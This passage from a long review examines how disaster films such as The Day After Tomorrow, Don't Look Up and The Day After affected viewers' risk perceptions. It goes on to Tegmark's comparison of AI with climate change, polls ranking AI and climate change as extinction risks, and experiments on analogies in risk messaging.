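Reusswig and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research ran a larger version of the same study in June and early July 2004. They matched the answers that 1,118 people gave before and after the film at cinemas in Berlin, Bremen, Magdeburg, Marburg, Munich and Potsdam. About a month later they reached 149 viewers by telephone, but could match only 101 of them to their earlier answers.

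The share of viewers who called climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% after the film, although the researchers had expected the film to make it seem more probable. Most of those who changed their answer chose "rather probable", which rose from 49.2% to 62.9%, while the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. In total, 310 people lowered their answer and 119 raised it. Careless or random answering can't explain this result, because it would have moved about as many people up as down.

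Among the viewers interviewed by telephone a month later, the drop had mostly lasted. Of the 99 who answered the question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 a month later. The number who thought it rather improbable rose from 4 to 7 and then to 11. The sample was small and limited to people who had volunteered their telephone numbers, but the results don't suggest that the doubt wore off as quickly as the Norwich viewers' worry.

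The share of viewers who considered climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. (One sentence in the study describes a fall, but its figures show a rise.) The share who considered it extremely dangerous for humanity as a whole stayed at about 56%. Like the viewers in Norwich, the Germans were therefore more alarmed in one respect and less convinced in another after the film.

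The film also changed which dangers viewers had in mind. When people chose the most dangerous consequences of climate change from a list, the share who picked cold spells rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share who picked rising seas rose from 36.6% to 47.8%. Fewer people chose heat, drought, food shortages or the loss of species, none of which the film shows, though some of these are among the most likely dangers. Tversky and Kahneman thought that one compelling scenario makes others harder to think of, and these answers look like an example.

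Viewers remained willing to act after seeing the film. The share who thought humanity could still hold back climate change, at least partly, rose from 45% to 55%, even though in the film it is already too late. The share who considered climate protection expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62.4% to 70.9%, and fewer people wanted to wait until the science was more certain. People's views of how hard it was for them personally to do something did not change significantly. Support grew mostly for action by governments and companies, which may be because a politician ignores a scientist in the film.

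When viewers were asked for an example of something they had learned, 22% of those who answered mentioned ways of limiting climate change. The film shows almost none, so these viewers must have drawn on what they already knew.

Reusswig and colleagues had no comparison group and warned readers to be careful with the word "impact". They also told respondents that the survey was about climate and came from a climate institute, which the Norwich interviewers had avoided doing. That may be partly why 36% of the German respondents gave interest in the climate as a reason for seeing the film.

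### American viewers and non-viewers

Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs a research programme on climate communication at Yale, used national surveys rather than questioning people in cinema queues. According to the National Science Foundation (2004), which funded the work, he set out to test the prediction that the film would change how likely and how severe Americans thought the effects of climate change were, and would replace their picture of gradual warming with one of sudden catastrophe.

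According to the abstract of *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), one survey took place a week before the film's release and another four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film so that there were enough to compare with everyone else. Leiserowitz's later account, *The Day After Tomorrow*, also mentions a third survey after four months but gives no separate results from it.

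Of those who had seen the film, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. More than 80% of viewers expected global warming to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. They were more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. Leiserowitz reports that the film's effects remained after he adjusted for politics and demographic differences.

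In both groups, more people called themselves concerned about global warming than said they worried about it. "Concerned" is an easy word to agree with, so the 11-point gap in concern probably overstates how much the groups differed in day-to-day worry.

The table sets the three studies side by side.

| | Norwich | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Same people before and after the film | Same people before and after; some telephoned a month later | Viewers compared with non-viewers in a national survey |
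| People | 301 | 1,118, of whom 101 also by telephone | National sample with extra viewers |
| Concern or danger | Concern up from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | "Extremely dangerous" for Germany up from 22% to 32%; for humanity unchanged | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers |
| Judged likelihood | Experiencing climate change in own lifetime: down from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | Climate change "very probable": down from 42% to 26% | More intense weather: over 80% of viewers, 72% of non-viewers |
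| Action | 44% meant to do more (asked only afterwards) | "Can still be held back" up from 45% to 55%; personal obstacles unchanged | Viewers more supportive of policy and readier to act |

### Why likelihood fell in Europe and not in America

The simplest explanation is that belief in climate change was already higher in some countries than in others. How We Get To Next's *The Day After the Day After Tomorrow* summarises a ten-year review by Yale Climate Connections, which found that the film had made Americans more inclined to believe in climate change but may have made things worse in Britain, Germany and Japan, where belief was already higher. Nine in ten of the German cinemagoers thought climate change probable before seeing the film, so their belief had more room to fall than to rise.

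The questions also differed, and this probably matters more. The Germans judged how likely climate change was in general. Before the film, most of them would have taken this to mean slow warming, melting ice and rising seas. They then watched a film in which climate change freezes New York. Reusswig and colleagues suspect that viewers became less sure climate change would happen because they now pictured it as the event in the film. If so, their estimates could fall without any loss of confidence in ordinary warming.

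The alternative explanation is that viewers dismissed the whole subject as fiction. The German answers count against this as the main cause, because only 10% called the film pure invention, while 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. It may still have happened to a minority, since 28% of those who left the cinema thinking climate change rather improbable called the film pure invention, compared with 7% of those who still thought it very probable. The explanation looks more plausible in Norwich, where the discussion groups talked mostly about how unbelievable the film was, but that evidence comes from only eleven people.

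The American survey asked about particular events, including the ones in the film, and viewers rated the film's events as more likely than non-viewers did. Some of that gap could have existed before they saw the film, but it seems unlikely that many Americans already expected global warming to cause an ice age and chose the film for that reason. The higher ratings for events in the plot are therefore better evidence of the film's influence than the difference in general concern. The German viewers' new interest in cold spells also suggests that the film influenced them, and that survey questioned the same people before and after they saw it.

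A film can therefore make the disaster it shows seem more possible while weakening belief in the broader danger it is supposed to represent. Availability theory predicts the first effect, because viewers can now picture the event, but not the second. The second seems to depend on viewers already having a different, less dramatic picture of the danger, as Europeans did of climate change in 2004. People who first encounter a speculative risk in a film have no earlier picture of it, so their estimates of the risk might simply go up.

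The Europeans also answered sooner, within minutes of the film ending, when asking them how likely the events were must have been much like asking whether they believed the film. The Americans answered up to about four weeks after the release. By then, some viewers might have remembered the images but forgotten their objections, though there is little sign of this in the German telephone interviews.

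Andrew Balmford and his Cambridge colleagues found the same general pattern by questioning some filmgoers before *The Day After Tomorrow* and others afterwards, so nobody answered the same questions twice. According to *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog report of their letter to *Science*, those who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science correctly. The greater concern in Norwich is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of repeated questioning. Connect4Climate (2024), which reviews a wider set of climate films, also reports mixed results, with concern generally rising, and adds that most of the research covers only a few films.

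### The film and the noise around it

*The Long Melt* (2015) cites Leiserowitz's finding that *The Day After Tomorrow* generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The film came out in an American election year. Svoboda (2024) describes premieres with environmental activists and voter registration tables, and Parker, reporting for Voice of America that June, found environmental groups, scientists and liberal organisations using the film to criticise the Bush administration.

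Public interest in global warming rose before the film was released. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart collected figures on visits to six websites about global warming from April to June 2004. Visits were unusually high from ten days before the release until 19 days after it. Trailers, reviews and arguments in the press must have caused the early rise.

Audience studies differ in how far they separate a film's effect from that of its publicity. People questioned at the cinema have already seen the trailer and perhaps read the reviews, so comparing their answers before and after the film mostly measures the effect of the film itself. If the publicity had already made them more concerned, this comparison understates the effect of the whole release. A comparison of viewers with non-viewers is harder to interpret, because people who see a film probably also pay more attention to the coverage,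 and they talk about the film afterwards.

The number of viewers limits a film's direct effect on national opinion. About a tenth of the American population saw this one. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. News coverage of the film could also have affected people who didn't see it, but the gap doesn't measure that effect.

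### Who buys a ticket

People usually choose films they expect to agree with. According to Big Think, *The Passion of the Christ* drew people who were already strongly religious, and very few Republicans saw *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on the Bush administration. Both films strengthened their audiences' existing beliefs. If a survey found more faith among viewers of *The Passion of the Christ*, it would mainly be because religious people had chosen to see it.

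Disaster films attract a much more mixed audience than films made by campaigners, which is one advantage of studying *The Day After Tomorrow*. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, studied one campaign film, *The Age of Stupid*, in which an old man in a ruined world of 2055 looks back at documentary footage from 2008 and wonders why nobody acted. Howell questioned 241 people before and after screenings in Edinburgh in March 2009. The climate was the main reason for coming for 61% of them, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned about it.

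Before the film, 82% of viewers were already "very concerned" about climate change, which left little room for an increase, and afterwards 83% were. Yet when Howell asked whether the film had increased their concern, 83% said it had, most of them by "a lot". Their concern may have grown in a way the scale could not measure, or they may have credited the film because they liked it. Either way, asking viewers whether a film affected them gives a very different answer from measuring their views before and after.

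The Edinburgh audience left the screening more motivated and more convinced that they could make a difference. When 162 of them answered again 10 to 14 weeks later, those gains had disappeared. Some reported changing their behavior, but a group this committed might have done so anyway.

The studies in Norwich and Germany are stronger evidence that the film had an effect, because self-selection alone can't explain why the same people changed their answers over an evening. Self-selection still limits how far the results apply to people who would never have gone to see it.

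### A comet in place of the climate

*Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, is a satire about two astronomers who discover that a comet will destroy life on Earth. The president worries about the midterm elections, television presenters want a lighter story, and a technology billionaire persuades the government to mine the comet instead of deflecting it. The comet stands for climate change, but people have since also applied the film to AI.

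Because the film never shows a warmer world, it can't make floods or droughts easier to imagine. Viewers have to treat the comet as a stand-in for climate change, and the similarities are mostly in how people respond. Experts give a warning, and powerful people find reasons to ignore it. One would therefore expect the film to change opinions about politicians and the press more than estimates of how likely climate disaster is. The comet is also a poor guide to that likelihood because, unlike climate change, it arrives on a known date and kills everyone at once.

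Melissa Merry and Rodger Payne (2025) questioned 2,045 people and found that absorption in the film mattered more than having watched it, as narrative transportation theory predicts. This suggests that surveys which record only whether someone saw a film miss much of its effect. But people who were already angry about climate policy probably found the satire more absorbing. Green and Brock found no such problem with their murder story, but a film that mocks one side of a political argument is much more likely to alienate the viewers it mocks.

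Potential Energy, an American climate campaign group that tests and advertises messages, found that the film's effects differed by party. A small average effect across all viewers could therefore hide larger effects among Democrats or Republicans. The finding deserves some caution because the group has an interest in which messages work, and because party is correlated with many other things, including which reviews people read and whether they already liked Leonardo DiCaprio, the film's star and a well-known climate campaigner. A difference between parties also doesn't show whether viewers were reacting to the story or to what their own side had said about it.

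### Nuclear war on television

In 1985, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, about a television film that a large part of the United States had watched on the same evening. According to the National Science Foundation's summary of Leiserowitz's later project, nobody had yet studied how motion pictures influence public perceptions of risk, which is true only if television films don't count.

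ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to an audience of about 100 million. It follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before, during and after a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan, who saw it in advance, wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would have a similar effect on the public, and conservatives feared it would. Feldman and Sigelman found much less change in political opinion than either side had expected.

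*The Day After* is the closest real case to the one Tversky and Kahneman had in mind when they remarked that a vivid film seems to make an accidental nuclear war appear more likely. It is an imperfect test of their idea because it shows in detail what a nuclear war would do but only sketches how one might start. The war begins in the background, through news bulletins about a crisis in Germany, and most of the running time is about burns, radiation sickness and hunger. Such a film could make nuclear war seem worse without making it seem more probable, and asking viewers whether they support arms control would not distinguish the two effects.

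Self-selection is a smaller problem here than it was in Edinburgh, since the large audience included people of every political opinion, but publicity is a bigger problem. ABC had sent out viewers' guides beforehand, newspapers had argued about the film for weeks, and straight after the broadcast the network showed an interview with the secretary of state and a debate that included Henry Kissinger and the astronomer Carl Sagan. People who watched all evening therefore heard several famous men interpret the drama about nuclear war they had just seen, which could also have influenced their views. People who missed the film had almost certainly heard about it, so comparing them with viewers would probably understate the effect of the whole event.

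## The comparison of AI with climate change, and how the public ranks the two

Adam McKay made *Don't Look Up* as a satire about climate change. Sixteen months after its release, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), called the film an even better parody of how people respond to AI. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. His essay develops in detail a comparison that others make in passing.

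In the usual comparison, scientists warn of a danger that is still some way off, but governments act too late because companies profit from what causes it and each country fears that holding back would help its rivals. Someone who thinks this happened with carbon dioxide may conclude it is happening again with AI.

Tegmark recasts common excuses for inaction on AI as remarks about an approaching asteroid (in the film it is a comet). "There is no asteroid" represents the belief that machines can never match human intelligence. "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" represents the view of people who, like the film's billionaire, want the wealth AI could bring. The argument that a pause would let China win becomes "make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He also addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which experimenters have since tested. He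 fears superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. He thinks it could destroy humanity without malice, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino because they wanted its horns and habitat for other purposes.

The essay contains little about the climate itself. Tegmark compares AI with a comet that McKay had already compared with climate change. The excuses come from climate politics, but the comparison with a comet makes AI catastrophe look more certain than anyone can show it to be.

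His opening figures have the same weakness. He asks readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, then reports a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI that chance. Astronomers would base their figure on measurements of an orbit, so they would largely agree, and further measurements would move that figure towards 0% or 100%. The AI researchers gave personal judgements, and their median answer in the 2023 survey was only 5%.

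The simplicity of the asteroid comparison also makes it appealing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, recommended the essay for newcomers partly because anyone can see that a 10% risk of a deadly asteroid is bad. Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, groups AI with climate change for a different reason, which doesn't depend on anyone being in denial. He sees both as examples of a recurring problem, in which a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to improve it and to damage it.

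### How alike are the two dangers?

Climate scientists can measure the cause of the harm directly. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have recorded the carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, when the level was about 315 parts per million. It is now above 420, and thermometers show the warming that came with it. Researchers have measured trends in AI too, some of them very steep, but these trends track what systems can do and how much they cost, and no instrument shows how close people are to losing control of them.

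The difference in theory is larger. Scientists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and Svante Arrhenius estimated the resulting warming in 1896. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually raises the temperature by roughly the same amount, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put in 2021 at probably between 2.5 and 4°C. Scientists still argue about the exact number, but there is a great deal of evidence against one as low as half a degree.

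For AI, Tegmark relies on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good from the 1960s. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument is easy to follow, but it contains no measured quantity like the degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody can work out from it how long each round would take, where the improvement would level off or what goals the final machine would have. Good noticed that few people outside science fiction discussed how to control such a machine, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

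Critics object that comparing AI with climate change makes AI catastrophe seem to have more scientific support than it does. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer said they did not understand the fear of extinction and asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

One reply is that the evidence for warming and its ordinary damage is strong, but the evidence that warming could end civilisation is much thinner. Tegmark lists radical climate change among the things people struggle to fear because they have never experienced them. The gap in evidence between AI and climate change is therefore narrower when their worst cases are compared, although scientists can still use climate models to make calculations. Another reply is that nobody can wait for a record of past cases when the first case might be the last. This is a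 fair reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable, and it would apply equally well to any imagined catastrophe.

AI has been catching up with climate change in one respect, official assessment. Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The first full International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August. Such bodies can report how far experts agree, but they can't settle disagreements that exist because evidence is missing.

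Tegmark himself doesn't extend the comparison to speed. He calls superintelligence "even more short-term" than climate change and expects that, once AI research no longer needs people, each round of improvement could take weeks or hours instead of years. Governments have negotiated over emissions for more than thirty years and still have useful decisions to make. If Tegmark is right, anyone who uses climate diplomacy as a model for AI will greatly overestimate how much time they have.

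Neither climate change nor AI is easier to reverse in every respect. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so nobody can quickly undo warming, but the damage increases gradually and every tenth of a degree avoided helps. Human extinction, which some people fear from AI, either happens or doesn't. Short of that, a company can withdraw an AI service in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

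The comparison is weakest on who is harmed. Much of the harm from emissions falls on poorer countries and on people not yet born, so a selfish government has a reason to keep burning fuel even if it accepts all the science. Extinction would kill the people who built the AI along with everyone else. Economists call the emitters' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by continuing whatever the others do. AI companies that believed in the danger would be closer to an assurance game, in which each would stop if it could be sure the rest would too. Tegmark describes something like this when he writes that "no player can pause alone" and calls the contest a suicide race. An agreement should be easier to keep in an assurance game, since nobody gains by breaking it. But this applies only to companies that take the danger seriously, and only to extinction, because lost jobs and misinformation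 mostly harm other people, as emissions do.

### When the industry gives the warning

Some oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of AI companies often warn about AI themselves. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on America's top AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

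This has led to an objection that climate scientists seldom face. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public. He says the companies took advantage of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and of journalists who assume that the people making a technology must know best. He is writing about the alarm after a young Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

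Ball may be right about why the story spread so easily, but that doesn't tell us whether it is true. Most Americans don't seem to share his suspicion. Landymore describes a Politico poll in which 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt.

### The statement that left out climate change

In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change came second. AI came last of the five named dangers with 4%, behind asteroids and pandemics.

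The following month, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement included the danger Americans ranked first but not climate change, which they ranked second. One reason to leave it out is that few climate scientists expect warming to cause extinction. But "societal-scale risks" is broad enough to include climate change, and some readers could take its absence as a judgement that it matters less. Including it might have put off other readers, particularly American conservatives.

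Rethink Priorities then asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement, and 59% did while 26% did not. In a follow-up survey, its researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% of this sample disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons by theme:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
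| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Climate change was among the most common "other problems". Younger people gave this kind of reason much more often than older people (43% against 28%), though the researchers had not planned to test for an age difference. Many of these people objected to how the statement ranked AI. Someone who thinks AI matters less than nuclear war can still want governments to act on it, so the 26% who disagreed with the statement were not all opposed to action.

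The last row of the table matters for the dispute over fiction. Calling the danger science fiction is common in published arguments, but hardly any of these people did so. They may have had the films in mind without mentioning them, but if so, most gave a more respectable objection instead.

### A blank space or a list

British adults gave a similar ranking in the summer of 2024, when Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 of them to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first, named by 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI, compared with 25% who named asteroids and other cosmic events.

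YouGov had asked the British public much the same question in 2023, but gave people a list and let them choose up to three dangers. Climate change was lower in this poll, at 38%, and AI was almost twice as high, at 17%. Climate change was lower partly because people chose about two items from YouGov's list, whereas nearly everyone filled in all three blank spaces in the other survey. The higher figure for AI is more striking because people chose fewer dangers overall.

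Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find it plausible, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Listing AI as an option removes both obstacles. Either explanation fits poorly with the idea that films have made a robot uprising the first disaster people think of. People should name a danger that comes easily to mind when they answer an open-ended question, but after four decades of *Terminator* films, fewer than one person in ten wrote down AI.

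Neither version shows how probable people think extinction is. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%. Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. In a YouGov poll that spring, which set no time limit, 44% called it somewhat or very likely.

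Questions about concern are the hardest to interpret, because some people answer them based on how likely the outcome seems. YouGov found that 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

### Polls in 2026

Recent polls suggest that alarm about AI has grown. In the Politico poll of September 2026, about two thirds of more than 2,000 American adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. Later that month, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous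 AI agents (33%). Some scientists also named misuse of AI, along with nuclear war, as a possible end of humanity this century, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026).

The polls worded their questions differently, so it is hard to say how much opinion has changed since 2023. Two thirds is three times the 22% who saw a moderate likelihood within fifty years, but about one and a half times YouGov's 44%. Pew Research Center has asked an identical question about AI in daily life each year, and the answers have changed little lately. In its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. People may have become more worried about extinction while feeling much the same about chatbots and automated decisions.

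Quinnipiac asked only about AI, so its figures don't show how the public ranks AI against climate change. Chapman University in California allows a better comparison because it asks Americans each year about a long list of possible fears. Chapman's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) explains that the researchers rank each fear by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid" of it, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

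Chapman questioned 1,221 adults in April, and the 2026 results came out in October. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that Americans were more afraid of AI than of climate change. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh, while climate change was outside the top ten. Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), on a Japanese news site, gives the percentages: 51.9% feared the effect on politics and 49.7% the effect on the economy.

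Whether AI outranks climate change in this survey depends on which AI fear one picks. According to Marketplace, fear of AI replacing people at work came just behind climate change. That fear had been ahead of climate change for at least two years before the headlines. In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), 46.8% feared that AI would replace people in the workforce and 38.4% feared "Climate Change Impacting Where I Live". The figures in Chapman's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) were 49.2% and 41.5%.

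The wording of those earlier lists probably lowered climate change's ranking. People could consider warming a disaster for the world but expect little of it in Ohio, whereas the item on AI covered the whole workforce. None of the AI fears ranked near the top in 2026 concerned extinction or machines escaping control.

AI also entered the top ten partly because the questionnaire changed. According to Chapman's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, 2026 was the first year the researchers asked several questions about AI, which made it more likely that one of them would rank highly. Many other fears had also declined. Biological warfare entered the top ten in 2026 even though the share of people afraid of it had fallen from 52.3% to 48.2%. The 49.2% who feared AI taking jobs in 2025 would have been enough for eighth place in 2026.

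Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, drew the most dramatic conclusion from the ranking, that AI frightens Americans more than a loved one's serious illness. The gap was 51.9% to 51.8%, far inside the margin of error, and the fear about the economy scored below both illness and death in the family. Tangermann does caution readers against relying on the exact order, and quotes a Chapman sociologist who warns that the top ten gives an incomplete picture.

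Few people name climate change or AI when pollsters ask about political priorities. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 6% of American voters named the environment and climate change as the first or second most important issue facing the country, and 4% named AI.

| Survey | What people were asked | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | The most likely cause of extinction, from a list | Second place | 4% |
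| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three likely causes of extinction, from a list | 38% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Three likely causes of extinction, no list | 58% | 9% |
| Chapman University, US, 2025 | Whether they fear each item | 41.5% (where I live) | 49.2% (replacing workers) |
| Karapaia on Chapman, US, 2026 | Whether they fear each item | Outside the top ten | 51.9% (politics), 49.7% (economy) |
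| Puck, US, 2026 | First or second most important issue | 6% (with environment) | 4% |

These results are compatible. People rank climate change above AI as a likely cause of extinction, but they rank AI higher on some questions about fear. The same voter could think climate change is more likely to end humanity, feel more afraid of what AI will do to elections, and choose a candidate because of grocery prices. However, the British and American extinction surveys are from 2023 and 2024, and people might rank the two differently after the warnings of 2026.

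### Would the comparison divide people by party?

American voters split by party on climate change, and some people who worry about AI fear that comparing it to climate change would divide voters over AI in the same way. A conservative who hears that AI is the new climate change might conclude that worrying about AI is another Democratic cause.

In the early surveys, people on the right were, if anything, slightly more likely to fear extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. In Britain a year later, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI. Both patterns may be side effects of opinion on climate change, because people on the right named climate change less often, which left them free to choose something else.

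By 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on several measures. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap was wider on pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. A Fox News poll found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. But the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, according to Gallup (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that NBC News found voters trusted neither party to handle the issue well.

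A party gap has appeared, but most voters in both parties still see a real danger. The polls can't show whether comparisons with climate change contributed to the gap, because Trump's support for the industry or the wish to regulate large companies could have produced the same result.

### Scientists who study a danger and scientists who build it

The comparison also assumes that people will listen to AI experts as they might listen to climate scientists. Researchers led by Dror Walter tested part of this assumption in a 2025 paper, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center summarises in *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. They asked a national sample of American adults how they saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on five qualities: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society.

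People viewed AI scientists more negatively than either of the other groups. The main reason was a perceived lack of prudence, particularly a belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though AI became more common in everyday life. This suggests that people did not distrust the field only because it was new. Views of AI scientists were less divided by party than views of climate scientists, and Walter concluded that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

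People can rate AI scientists low on prudence and still believe warnings about AI. Climate scientists study a danger that other people create, while many of the AI researchers who warn about AI systems also help build them. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless is partly agreeing with Tegmark. Both attitudes appeared in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost as many shared the concern about human survival that several of those leaders had voiced.

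## Experiments on analogies and framing in risk messages

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI with climate change changes how people see AI's risks. Researchers have studied how people react to information about AI's own effect on the environment, but that is a different question. Writers such as Tegmark expect the comparison to help people take AI seriously, while others fear it would divide people by party, but both views are guesses.

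The closest evidence comes from experiments that likened climate change to an illness, crime to a wild animal or geoengineering to nature, and from tests of different ways to describe the dangers of AI. Messages like these can improve understanding of a danger, raise concern about it or increase support for a policy, but achieving one of these effects does not guarantee the others. Someone who learns from a comparison with climate change that harm can build up over decades may understand the argument better but feel less worried, because decades sound like plenty of time. Someone else may support an AI treaty without feeling worried.

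### Agreeing with a comparison

The Center for AI Safety's statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

These polls can't show how the comparison affected people's answers, because everyone who answered had read it. To find out, a pollster would have to give a random half of the sample the same sentence without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war.

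Some people disliked the comparison. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes one who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" and another who thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale as large world crises. The researchers warn that comparisons with other major threats could provoke a backlash. They also point out that "alongside" could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that it deserves a place on the list. A person who rejects the first meaning might accept the third and be no less worried about AI.

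A comparison with climate change could meet the same objection. One respondent wrote, "I think climate change is a closer problem." A campaigner who tells such a person that AI is like climate change may prompt them to rank the two and put AI second.

### Climate change as an illness

Climate communicators explain their subject with analogies, comparing the Earth to a greenhouse or the atmosphere to a bathtub that fills with carbon dioxide. In *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017) looked for analogies that would help people think about what to do when the future is uncertain.

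In June 2015, researchers gave 400 American adults a passage about climate change. One version, about 350 words long, compared climate change to a disease and cast the reader as the patient's guardian. Another compared preparing for climate change to protecting a house from flood and fire, and a third asked readers to imagine themselves on a jury. The control group read a passage with no analogy. The researchers analysed the answers of the 353 people who correctly recalled which analogy, if any, they had read.

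On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated how much the passage had helped them think about climate change. The version with the medical analogy scored 0.77 points higher than the plain one, and the versions with the other two analogies scored about 0.4 points higher. But none of the analogies significantly improved readers' knowledge of what causes climate change.

The researchers also asked about points that matter for decisions, such as whether climate change will get worse if nobody acts, whether it may bring greater catastrophes than any before, and whether the activities that cause it also make life comfortable. On five of eight such measures, conservatives who read the medical analogy agreed about half a point more than conservatives in the comparison group. Liberals, who already tended to accept many of these points, did not change.

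Raimi and colleagues repeated the experiment that December with 190 people, using only the medical analogy. Readers again found it helpful, but this time conservatives' beliefs hardly changed. The only detectable change was among liberals, who became more aware that nobody can predict exactly where and when serious damage will occur. The analogy had no effect on whether people wanted to act quickly or wait, or on their support for nine policies, including a fuel tax and an international treaty on emissions.

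When the researchers combined the two experiments, the medical analogy's average effect was below 0.2 standard deviations on every belief. A small benefit is still possible, because each group had fewer than 100 people and the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 250 to detect an effect of that size reliably. The policy result is also hard to interpret, since an analogy that barely changes beliefs is unlikely to change policy preferences through them.

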